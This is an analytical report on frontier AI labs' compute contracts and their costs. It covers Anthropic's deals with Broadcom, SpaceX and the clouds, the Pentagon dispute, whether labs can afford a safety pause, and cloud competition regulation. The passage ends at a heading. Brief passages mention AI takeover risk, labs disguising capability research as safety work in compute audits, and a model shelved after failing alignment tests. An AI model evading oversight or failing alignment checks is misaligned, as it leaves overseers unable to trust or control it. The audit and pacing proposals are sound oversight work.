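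A shareholder without votes may still have influence if the lab needs its money. Amazon's agreement limits it to 12% of Anthropic, and Google's limits it to 14.99%, but each can waive its own limit. Amazon already has an economic stake of about 9%, and could convert its loans to Anthropic into a further 11%.

Broadcom's financing could cost Anthropic more just when Anthropic is struggling. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent with notes, which are loans that Broadcom can convert into shares. The interest rate is normally 9%. If Anthropic misses its revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85% of the market price. On $10 billion of notes, Anthropic would owe an extra $400 million a year in interest or, if Broadcom converted them all,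 have to give it about $11.8 billion of shares.

Broadcom also has a strong reason to keep Anthropic in business. In a $63 billion deal announced in October, lenders are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has to make up the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. Suppose $50 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $20 billion:

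Broadcom's payment = 0.725 × $50 billion − $20 billion = $16.25 billion

Its maximum loss is about $43 billion. TPUs are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia chips because fewer companies can use them. The hold-up problem therefore affects both Anthropic, which has committed to a specialised chip, and its supplier, which has committed to Anthropic.

### Leasing data centres without a cloud provider

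Anthropic also leases chips directly and puts them in dedicated data centres that other companies operate for it. It calls this Anthropic Direct, and the first site opened in 2026. Leasing this way should reduce the profit it pays to cloud companies and how much they learn about its work.

Anthropic is still a long way from owning the machines it uses. In the first half of 2026, it spent $482 million on property and equipment, while its signed leases that had not yet begun totalled $321.4 billion, about 670 times as much, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reports that the investors Macquarie and GIC (Singapore's sovereign wealth fund) will fund one group of new American data centres and own the buildings.

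The commitments can also last longer than a cloud contract. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre agreements run for 20 years, with take-or-pay payments and no cap on the fuel costs it must cover. Its Broadcom chip leases last five years, so it could still be paying for the same gas-fired power plant after replacing its chips three times.

A large company can borrow cheaply for such projects, but lenders have only a short record by which to judge Anthropic. Google has helped by acting as guarantor for a data centre in Louisiana, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans*. Anthropic can do without Google's cloud there, but it needed Google's guarantee to get the building. Anthropic says the money from its share sale could give it more freedom to choose equipment and lenders.

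### xAI and the Colossus lease

xAI went further than Anthropic and built its own data centres in Memphis. Colossus 1, which it built in 2024 to train its Grok models, has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. xAI avoided the cloud companies' profit margins, which Fortune (2026) puts at more than 30%, and no cloud provider could refuse it capacity.

Owning the machines also left xAI responsible for keeping them in use. In May 2026, three months after SpaceX absorbed xAI, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Fortune quotes an estimate that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year, compared with more than $40 billion for Anthropic, and says Grok had not used all of the site's capacity. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a different explanation from Bloomberg, that SpaceX had struggled with mismatched chips and with delays in linking Colossus 1 to its other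 data centres. Both explanations may be right, since a site that is hard to use for training is worth more to a company with many customers to serve.

Anthropic, by contrast, was short of computing power. Its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, but it had planned for tenfold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX could deliver the whole site within a month, much sooner than a new data centre of that size could have been built.

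The contract soon covered part of Colossus 2 as well. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's own share-sale filing, which gives a fee of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or $15 billion a year, after two cheaper months at the start. For about 325,000 GPUs, that comes to

$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $5.30 per GPU-hour

An H100 typically rented for about $2 an hour in 2024. The comparison is rough because newer GPUs do far more work per hour and SpaceX's fee includes storage and networking, but SpaceX was not charging a low price.

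The companies have since enlarged the deal several times. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity in December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). That is about $37 billion a year, more than twice the original fee. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent an average of about $3.3 billion a month on all its compute in the third quarter, so SpaceX, the supplier that can leave most easily, is becoming one of its most important.

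Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the short term was SpaceX's idea. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he promised Anthropic a reasonable way out but also said he had told the company that SpaceX might need the capacity "back at some point". Under the present terms, SpaceX could take back the last of it around the end of June 2027. Anthropic usually buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so 90 days' notice would leave it without replacement capacity for 9 to 15 months unless it had already arranged some or could find it on the expensive short-term market.

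Anthropic also strengthens a competitor, SpaceX, by paying it rent. SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. If SpaceX delivers all the agreed computing capacity, Anthropic's rent would be about $9.3 billion a quarter, and SpaceX can spend some of it on training Grok.

SpaceX takes risks too, because Anthropic provided about 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*, and can also leave on 90 days' notice. When reports in November suggested that Anthropic might leave after the middle of 2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, but that he thought the opposite might happen (凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a Chinese news report). He has a good case while compute is scarce, but in a glut SpaceX would have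 to find another tenant for a very large number of chips or use them itself.

Rental income has also changed how SpaceX treats its own lab. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that more than half of SpaceX's revenue now comes from renting compute to Anthropic and Google. Musk has warned SpaceX's engineers that wasting GPUs is a firing offence and that renting the machines out might be more profitable than developing new AI. He has also sidelined some of the company's own projects, including the image and video generator Grok Imagine. xAI's data centres once existed for Grok, but its researchers now have to compete with paying customers for GPUs.

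### How Google DeepMind competes for Google's chips

Google DeepMind has used machines owned by its parent company for years. No outside cloud company can cut off its access to them, but it has to share them with Google's search, advertising and cloud businesses.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's compute costs Google less than $1 an hour for an H100-equivalent. But the full cost of DeepMind's research also includes the profit Google could have made by renting out the chips. At the $1.95 an hour that Epoch AI assumed for Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024, 100,000 H100-equivalents would bring in about $1.7 billion a year and cost Google less than $0.9 billion. If Google gives those machines to DeepMind, it loses about $0.8 billion a year in profit on top of what they cost.

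Anthropic is one of the customers affected by that choice. According to a funding announcement from GIC, an investor in Anthropic, Google and Broadcom agreed to supply the company with five gigawatts of new TPU capacity. At the efficiency of the Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2025, that would be about 4.7 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as DeepMind was using then. The capacity will take years to arrive, and DeepMind's fleet will grow in the meantime.

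An outside customer may even have a firmer claim on a particular chip than the company's own researchers. If Google fails to deliver computing power it has sold to Anthropic, it breaks a contract and may lose the payments, whereas if it delays a DeepMind experiment, DeepMind can only appeal to Google's managers. Google still has strong reasons to supply DeepMind, because it uses DeepMind's Gemini models in its own products and wants to stay ahead of the rivals that rent its chips.

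Google owns a quarter of the world's compute but is still short of it, as its rental from SpaceX shows. If Google gives DeepMind too little, DeepMind can't easily get more from another provider. It faces less risk than Anthropic that a supplier will withdraw, but has much less freedom to look for a better one.

### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US government came close to testing how well having several suppliers protects a lab. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude without limits, ruling out mass domestic surveillance among other uses. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial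 activity with Anthropic", as TechInformed reported.

Taken literally, the order would have threatened Anthropic's access to computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Defense Department, so each would have had to choose between the military and Anthropic as a customer. Using all three providers would have been no safer than using one, because the order applied to all of them.

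Neither Trump nor Hegseth cited any legal authority, according to *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026). The order went much further than the law Anthropic expected the department to use, which lets it exclude certain systems from its own purchases. Congress wrote that law with foreign adversaries in mind, and The Next Web (2026) reports that the government had never before applied the "supply chain risk" label to an American company.

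The formal notice arrived in the first week of March. According to The Next Web, it required military contractors to certify that they don't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. This restricts contractors' use of Claude but doesn't stop a cloud company from selling computing power to Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the notice applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defence. Google and Amazon also kept offering Claude to their other customers, as Digital Today reported.

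The threat to Anthropic's suppliers was therefore real for about a week, but none of the three withdrew. All of them now have much larger contracts with Anthropic. Its minimum payments to Google start in April 2026 and those to Amazon in May, a month or two after the order.

Such pressure might succeed another time. A California judge ruled for Anthropic, a judge in Washington DC sided with the government in a separate and narrower case, and both rulings were under appeal in late October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A government with clearer legal authority over cloud companies could do far more. The administration also pushed in the other direction, threatening to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic provide its technology. Some senators called it incoherent to treat a company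 as both a security risk and indispensable, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

### Comparing the arrangements

The table compares these cases with OpenAI's original arrangement with Microsoft. In every row, a lab that wants to grow also depends on TSMC and the memory makers, and on governments that could restrict them.

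| Arrangement | Exclusivity | Cost of switching | Fixed obligations | Who can cut off supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cloud (OpenAI with Microsoft from 2019) | Azure only at first; Microsoft later had a right of first refusal | High, because the lab has little capacity elsewhere | Large spending promised to one provider | The provider |
| Several long-term suppliers (Anthropic with Google, Amazon, Broadcom and Microsoft) | No supplier has all the lab's work | Fairly low for some customer requests, very high for leaving a main supplier | Very large minimums, owed whatever the usage, until as late as 2036 | Each supplier for its own part, if it breaks the contract |
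| Short lease from a rival (Anthropic with SpaceX) | None | Low if other Nvidia GPUs are free, high in a shortage | Small once the first periods end in early 2027 | The rival, on 90 days' notice |
| Owning the data centres (xAI before SpaceX absorbed it) | None | High, because the lab has already paid for the machines and has to fill them | Cost of buildings, chips and power | Power companies and, if the lab borrowed, its lenders |
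| Part of a company that owns the fleet (Google DeepMind) | Close to complete, since the parent decides | Not the lab's decision | The parent carries them | The parent's managers |

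## Can a lab with large compute contracts slow down for safety?

A lab that slows down training still has to pay for the compute it has contracted to rent. In September 2026 Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade, and it would owe about 80% of that even if it used none of the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). A long halt would therefore be very expensive if the machines stood idle, but much less so if the lab could use them for other work. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the capacity the lab could use that way.

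### The case that a lab can't afford to stop

Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, but its customers have not made matching commitments to Anthropic. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Its five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

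Customers also move quickly to new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic told investors it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. On this argument, a lab that stops training will soon have nothing new to sell and will lose customers while its bills keep rising.

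The 80% figure doesn't show how many customers would leave if no new Claude appeared, because even customers who were happy with an old Claude would switch to a better one. How many would leave depends on what else they could buy. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail closed ones by about four months. A lab that stopped alone for six months would probably face better models from its rivals and free ones about as good as its own. If all the leading labs stopped together, most of that pressure would disappear.

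Even a lab that stopped alone would take years to run out of money. Anthropic had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, as thezvi notes, and its share sale in November raised another $81 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest compute contracts will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year, and sales partners and marketing take about 19% of revenue. If revenue stayed at that level while those contracts ran at full cost, then

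yearly shortfall = $103 billion − 0.81 × $67 billion ≈ $49 billion

The $213 billion would cover this for a little over four years. If half the revenue disappeared, the shortfall would be about $76 billion a year and the money would last less than three years. The estimate leaves out wages and smaller contracts, and lenders would become nervous long before the money ran out. Still, a halt of several months wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic, though a halt of several years might if its rivals didn't halt too.

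### Putting the machines to other work

A lab that stops trying to make its models more capable doesn't have to turn off its chips, since it can use them to serve customers or run safety experiments. Labs already lose some sales when they use chips for training. Meritz Securities, a South Korean broker, estimates that OpenAI gave up at least $1.21 billion of revenue by using chips for about ten weeks to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Parkiet's *Siedem firm technologicznych zainwestuje 9 bln USD w infrastrukturę AI*. Longer gaps between models could therefore help a lab's finances. This has made some people suspicious of executives who call for a slowdown, but Hsiao (2026) points out in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* that public evidence doesn't establish that cost pressure was their motive.

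The most detailed plan for moving compute in this way comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It has four steps:

1. The lab logs every job on its chips, including the GPU-hours, the type of chip and who ran it. For an experiment it also records the code and data, and for inference the model and the number of tokens.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, and AI and human reviewers sort the jobs. Work that makes models more capable counts as capability research even if it also helps safety.
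3. It publishes the share of each category, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capability work.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

Dean and Larsen want labs to publish these figures in documents that carry penalties for false statements, such as their financial reports. Once outsiders can trust the figures, labs can agree to move compute away from capability research, or a government can require them to. The table shows Dean and Larsen's example.

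| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer data used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that adds little to capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The lab's compute bill is the same in both columns, but it has 2.7 times as much compute for customers. It would earn more than before unless its price per unit of compute fell by more than 63%.

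That is a large cushion, but only if customers bought nearly three times as much. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate 2.7-fold growth would take about eight months. A lab that switched overnight would probably have to cut prices or leave some machines idle, although Anthropic says it has been turning demand away. Old models also lose value. Yeni Şafak quotes Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, no doubt partly because serving has become cheaper. Reallocation therefore pays best in a pause that lasts months.

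Capping the share of a lab's compute that goes to capability research also doesn't cap the amount. If a lab's fleet grows fourfold a year, 20% of it will be as much compute as the original 66% after about ten months. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think that delay most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

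#### Loopholes

Dean and Larsen describe several ways their scheme could fail. A lab could do capability research on outside machines that its logs don't cover, or describe that research as safety work. Either could happen without anyone intending to deceive. Executives could also lie, or staff could hide projects from them.

They accept that their basic method couldn't verify a real slowdown, because labs would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that much stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the lab's compute, a lab that reported using 20% for capability research might really be using 26%. Auditors could tell a deep cut from no cut, but they might miss a lab exceeding its limit by almost a third. The 6% figure is also based on argument, not a trial audit.

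An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would require labs to use perhaps 25% of their compute for safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. The publication requirement is meant to avoid the problem of telling safety work from capability work, since a lab that used this compute for capability research would be helping its competitors. However, labs would keep their best methods out of these experiments, which could make the safety work less useful. The paper also acknowledges that requiring a fixed share would gain most of the extra time early on, when AI is weaker. The extra time would be worth more later, when more capable AI could help with the safety research.

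### How Anthropic divides its compute

Anthropic has published a small part of what Dean and Larsen want. In a sample week in July, about 6% of its compute for AI research went to safety, as did 12% of the compute for research that AI itself carried out, according to *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* in The Indian Express. Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capabilities equally.

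In the table, the imaginary lab gives 4 of its 70 points of research compute to non-capability work before pacing, which is also about 6%. With pacing, it gives 11 of 31, or 35%. Anthropic would have to raise the share it gives to safety about sixfold to match that.

The 6% figure comes from a single week, which is a small sample, and the company did the classifying. Still, fixed payments can't explain a figure that low, because Anthropic owes its suppliers the same amount whichever jobs it runs. Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people. The pressure to favour model development comes mostly from competition with rivals, and indirectly from the need to earn enough to pay for the next, much larger batch of machines.

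### What the labs have done

In its original safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic pledged not to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, describes how Anthropic removed that pledge on 24 February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion. The new version has a nonbinding list of safety goals, regular risk reports, and recommendations for the whole industry. According to the newsletter Memorandum, it also sets two conditions for a pause: Anthropic must be leading the frontier, and there must be a material risk of catastrophe. A lab in second place would therefore not meet them, however dangerous its models.

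The compute contracts were probably not the main reason for the change. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the end of June. The minimum payments to Google and Amazon, which make up most of the increase, begin in April and May. Competition is a better explanation, since the condition about leading the frontier concerns rivals. But Anthropic was surely planning its expansion by February, and a promise to stop training would have made that expansion harder to finance.

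Since then, Anthropic has called for a collective slowdown. In June it argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, according to Buntz (2026), *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*. It would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did so too, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. On 12 September Amodei urged the industry to slow down, and ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The company explained that Amodei had meant future models that could fully automate AI research, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

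Some critics think Anthropic's business rules out stopping. thezvi reads the company's share-sale filing as saying that its core plan is to use AI to speed up its own research, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. If so, slowing that research would mean giving up the plan, which is a bigger obstacle than paying for rented compute. Rodriguez (2026) argues more generally in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that a lab which holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so nobody wants to go first.

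Yet Anthropic did slow down a little without its rivals. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that on 30 November Amodei announced the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable" but said the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for capability research.

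Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original start date, and that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. New Claude models also went on sale in September and November as usual. The author still believes something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay is good evidence that large contracts don't prevent a short pause in one training run. It is weak evidence about whether they would prevent a general halt, because the rest of Anthropic's research could continue.

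OpenAI has also held models back, despite its enormous spending commitments. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Earlier in the year OpenAI had stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security, because Astra had proved extremely good at hacking. But Rodriguez adds that outside testers then told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, its safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

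A lab that holds back a finished model loses sales but can use the chips for other work, and OpenAI had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale in November. Anthropic had the longest delay in these cases, holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei thinks this gave up much of a lead of several months.

The LessWrong post *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* proposes that Anthropic stop capability research for three months, move all its resources to safety, and let outsiders verify the pause. Anthropic could afford this, but the main drawback would be losing its competitive position, since the leading American labs are usually about three months apart.

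Amodei also worries that a pause would let authoritarian states build AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States would probably stay ahead if all the American labs slowed down, because Chinese labs learn a lot from American models and the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute. American labs would lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones. This is a good reply to Amodei's worry if the whole American industry slows down modestly, but it doesn't help a single lab that stops while its American rivals continue.

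### Could suppliers or investors demand or block a slowdown?

Anthropic's suppliers have little formal power over whether it slows down. Google and Amazon hold shares without votes on ordinary matters, and the co-founders control most decisions. A supplier also has little reason to object to a pause of a few months if it still receives its minimum payment. Amazon and Google might gain if Anthropic moved computing power from training to serving customers, because they keep part of what customers pay for Claude on their clouds.

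Broadcom's financing is the closest thing to a penalty for slowing down, because it costs Anthropic more if revenue falls short. But a pause might not reduce revenue if the machines were used to serve paying customers instead.

SpaceX could put more pressure on Anthropic, since it will soon be able to end its contract on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei's call in September, so he could in theory make the lease conditional on a slowdown. But if he took the machines back, he could use them for his own lab, so the threat might not slow the industry.

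Investors have more influence over labs that need to raise money again. After the September call to slow AI development, a fund of chip companies fell 6% in a day while a fund of software companies rose 5%, according to Infobae's *Los llamados a frenar el desarrollo de la IA* (2026). Analysts at Bernstein replied that slower development needn't mean less investment. The fund manager Invesco wrote in *Are we slowing down AI progress?* that a real slowdown would threaten one of the two main sources of demand for compute, but it doubted that the labs were serious about slowing down.

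Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay. A major stock index also added the company that day, which forced index funds to buy, so the rise doesn't clearly show that investors approved of the delay. They at least didn't punish a short pause, but lenders might react differently to a long one, since Anthropic's bonds are already rated one notch below investment grade.

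### Contract terms that would make a pause cheaper

Suppose a lab pays $40 billion a year for compute and cuts capability research from 66% to 20% of it for six months. The bill for the machines it frees is

0.46 × $40 billion × 0.5 years = $9.2 billion

| What happens to the freed machines | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|
| They stand idle | $9.2 billion |
| The lab sublets them for 70% of what it pays | $2.8 billion |
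| The supplier lets the lab defer them for a 10% fee | $0.9 billion |
| Customers pay at least what the machines cost | Nothing |

The prices are invented, but some real contracts already have useful flexibility. Nscale bills Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, and the AMD agreement has no fixed dollar commitment. There is also a market for spare machines. SpaceX found a tenant for Colossus 1, and Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta could rent out capacity if it had built too much, according to Hindustan Times' *Will Someone Finally Blink in the AI Spending War?*.

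A lab that saves money by reselling or deferring its compute may speed up a competitor, though. During a shortage, a supplier will readily let a lab defer its machines because it can rent them to someone else, who may be a rival that hasn't paused. The cautious lab could restrict who rents the machines and accept a lower price, or keep them to serve its own customers. If all the labs paused together, none would gain an advantage this way, but they would all have spare machines to rent out at once and would get less for them.

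A contract could also tie delivery to safety, for example by letting a lab postpone its next batch of chips if its latest model failed a specified test. Some of Anthropic's commitments already depend on financing, buildings and regulatory approval, so another condition wouldn't be strange. The supplier would charge for the risk and would want an outsider to judge the test, since a lab with too few customers might invent a safety problem to delay delivery. Banks that lend against the lab's rent payments would probably resist.

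Such terms are easiest to get before a lab signs. Anthropic has already signed for most of the capacity it will receive in the next few years. It may have more room to bargain over the TPU capacity it expects between 2028 and 2031, for which payments still depend on how much capacity becomes available and the conditions for deploying it.

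## Do the ties between labs and cloud providers harm competition?

The contracts that make it expensive for a lab to pause can also affect companies that never signed them. Competition authorities use the term "theory of harm" for an account of how a deal could weaken competition. Four such theories come up repeatedly about AI partnerships:

- A provider could keep scarce compute from developers that compete with its partner.
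- It could favour its partner's models on its own sales platform, or keep them off other clouds.
- Customers who want a particular model could become tied to the cloud that sells it.
- A provider could gain influence over a lab through a deal that merger law doesn't cover.

British, European and American authorities have investigated these ties but have not ruled that any of the partnerships broke competition law. The British merger cases ended before anyone had to decide whether the partnerships had harmed competition.

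### Who gets scarce compute

Suppose a cloud provider owns a quarter of one lab and refuses to rent machines to a rival lab. The rival loses $2 billion of profit, half of which goes to the first lab, so the provider gains $250 million through its stake. If the machines then stand idle, the provider loses its own profit on them, say $1 billion, and is worse off for refusing. If another customer rents them at the same price, the refusal costs the provider nothing. In a shortage, another customer is likely to take the machines, so refusing a rival costs little, and the rival has more trouble finding machines elsewhere.

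Even so, the providers have mostly been willing to sell compute to their competitors. Google supplies Anthropic and OpenAI, which both compete with DeepMind, and Microsoft sells Azure capacity to Anthropic. But these are enormous customers, and a start-up that wants a few thousand chips may not be treated the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic have reserved much of the future capacity through long contracts, and a start-up has to bid for the rest at prices that have been rising.

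A shortage of computing power would raise prices even if no cloud provider owned shares in a lab. To blame the partnerships, a competition authority would have to show that providers turned away developers who would have paid as much as the partner labs. A provider's investment may also pay for data centres that nobody would otherwise have built.

The best defence of the partnerships is that they created competitors. The law firm Linklaters points out that the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, has accepted that partnerships may be essential to the success of independent developers. OpenAI couldn't raise enough in donations, and without Microsoft's first billion it would probably have stayed too small to challenge Google. An Amazon spokesperson said that investing in Anthropic "helps to spur entry and competition" (quoted in the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s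 partnership with AI firm Anthropic*). This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because Anthropic, since its share sale, no longer needs a cloud company as its main investor.

Exclusive contracts can also hurt other cloud companies, because few customers other than frontier labs buy enough compute to justify building a data centre. The CMA worried that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI might weaken competition in renting out AI chips, because OpenAI was such an important customer. That worry has faded since OpenAI signed with other suppliers.

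### Access to the best models

Microsoft sells cloud services and office software as well as compute, so it could gain by keeping OpenAI's models from companies that compete with it in those markets. Until April 2026, customers could generally use OpenAI's models through an API only on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft's control of compute had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds.

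Its investigators also examined individual deals. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration didn't go ahead, and the other company seems to have built its own product on OpenAI's API instead. Microsoft was apparently content, however, for OpenAI to make a deal with Apple. The first case suggests that Microsoft may have caused the collaboration to fall through, but the published decision leaves out the passages that might show whether it did.

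This theory is weaker now that the leading labs sell through several clouds. A provider can still favour certain models in subtler ways, for example by making one the default or by building it into software that customers already use.

The CMA is now examining a related question. In October 2026 it proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software such as Word, Excel and Teams, which has about 20 million monthly users in the UK. The status would let the CMA set rules for Microsoft's conduct without accusing it of wrongdoing. The CMA also plans to investigate whether other AI companies can compete on equal terms with Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Microsoft says its products, including Copilot, are open and work alongside competing services, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*. The CMA has to decide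 by February 2027.

### Customers tied to one cloud

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) provides the fullest evidence on lock-in and concluded that competition was not working well. Microsoft and Amazon each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, while Google had 5% to 10%. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year.

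Low switching could simply mean that customers are happy. But the CMA also found that they faced fees for moving their data out, incompatible features between clouds, and staff whose skills didn't transfer. Microsoft and Amazon had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, which new competitors would normally erode. The CMA gave an illustration of what was at stake. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and if prices were 5% higher than in a competitive market, the overcharge would be

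£10.5 billion − (£10.5 billion ÷ 1.05) = £0.5 billion a year

The CMA was less worried about the kinds of contract terms that labs accept. It found that rivals could profitably compete against discounts for customers who commit to spend a certain amount. It didn't think free cloud credits were harming competition either, though it said they could if their value or scope grew.

The CMA also found in July 2025 that AI had not yet changed competition between clouds much, because few customers chose a cloud for its AI models. That finding may be out of date, since the big clouds' sales of Claude and other AI models have grown greatly since then. TechSpot reports that AI is driving demand for cloud infrastructure and that Amazon and Microsoft are keeping much of that demand within their own ecosystems. The CMA expected AI to matter more to customers over time.

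#### What Britain did next

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft strategic market status in cloud services. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to start the investigations needed for this for the time being. The law firm Macfarlanes calls that decision a surprise in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. The board instead accepted voluntary changes from both companies and investigated Microsoft's business software.

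According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), Amazon and Microsoft agreed to drop data-transfer fees for at least 180 days for customers who switch providers, and to reduce fees for customers who use several clouds. They are also connecting their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. But the CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's software licences, which can make Microsoft's programs more expensive to run on other clouds.

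Kip Meek, who chaired the inquiry, told The Stack that the decision was sensible and pragmatic. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warned that voluntary commitments from big companies are hard to enforce. The CMA can still open a formal investigation, which gives the companies a reason to keep their promises. In October it said they had made real improvements but had more to do, and it will report again in spring 2027. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) lists the latest step, a November questionnaire to cloud developers about two technical obstacles, systems that control staff access and Kubernetes, which is software for running applications on many machines.

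#### The European Commission

The European Union may go further. In November 2025 the European Commission opened three inquiries under the Digital Markets Act, a law that puts special duties on "gatekeepers" between businesses and their customers (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). It opened two to determine whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds are gatekeepers, and the third to determine whether the law suits cloud computing.

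Neither Amazon's nor Microsoft's cloud service meets the law's numerical thresholds, but the European Commission's preliminary view is that both are important gateways and should count as gatekeepers (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). A Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*, said a final decision was due in November 2026 but could slip. The most recent account, TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, cites Reuters' sources, who expect the decision within a few weeks.

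If designated, the companies would have six months to comply with rules on interoperability (letting products from different companies work together), lock-in and favouring their own services. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide annual turnover. Amazon argues that the European market is already competitive and that the EU's Data Act covers interoperability between clouds. The rules are meant to protect cloud customers in general, but a ban on favouring one's own services could also affect how Amazon and Microsoft present rival AI models on their platforms.

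### Influence without a merger

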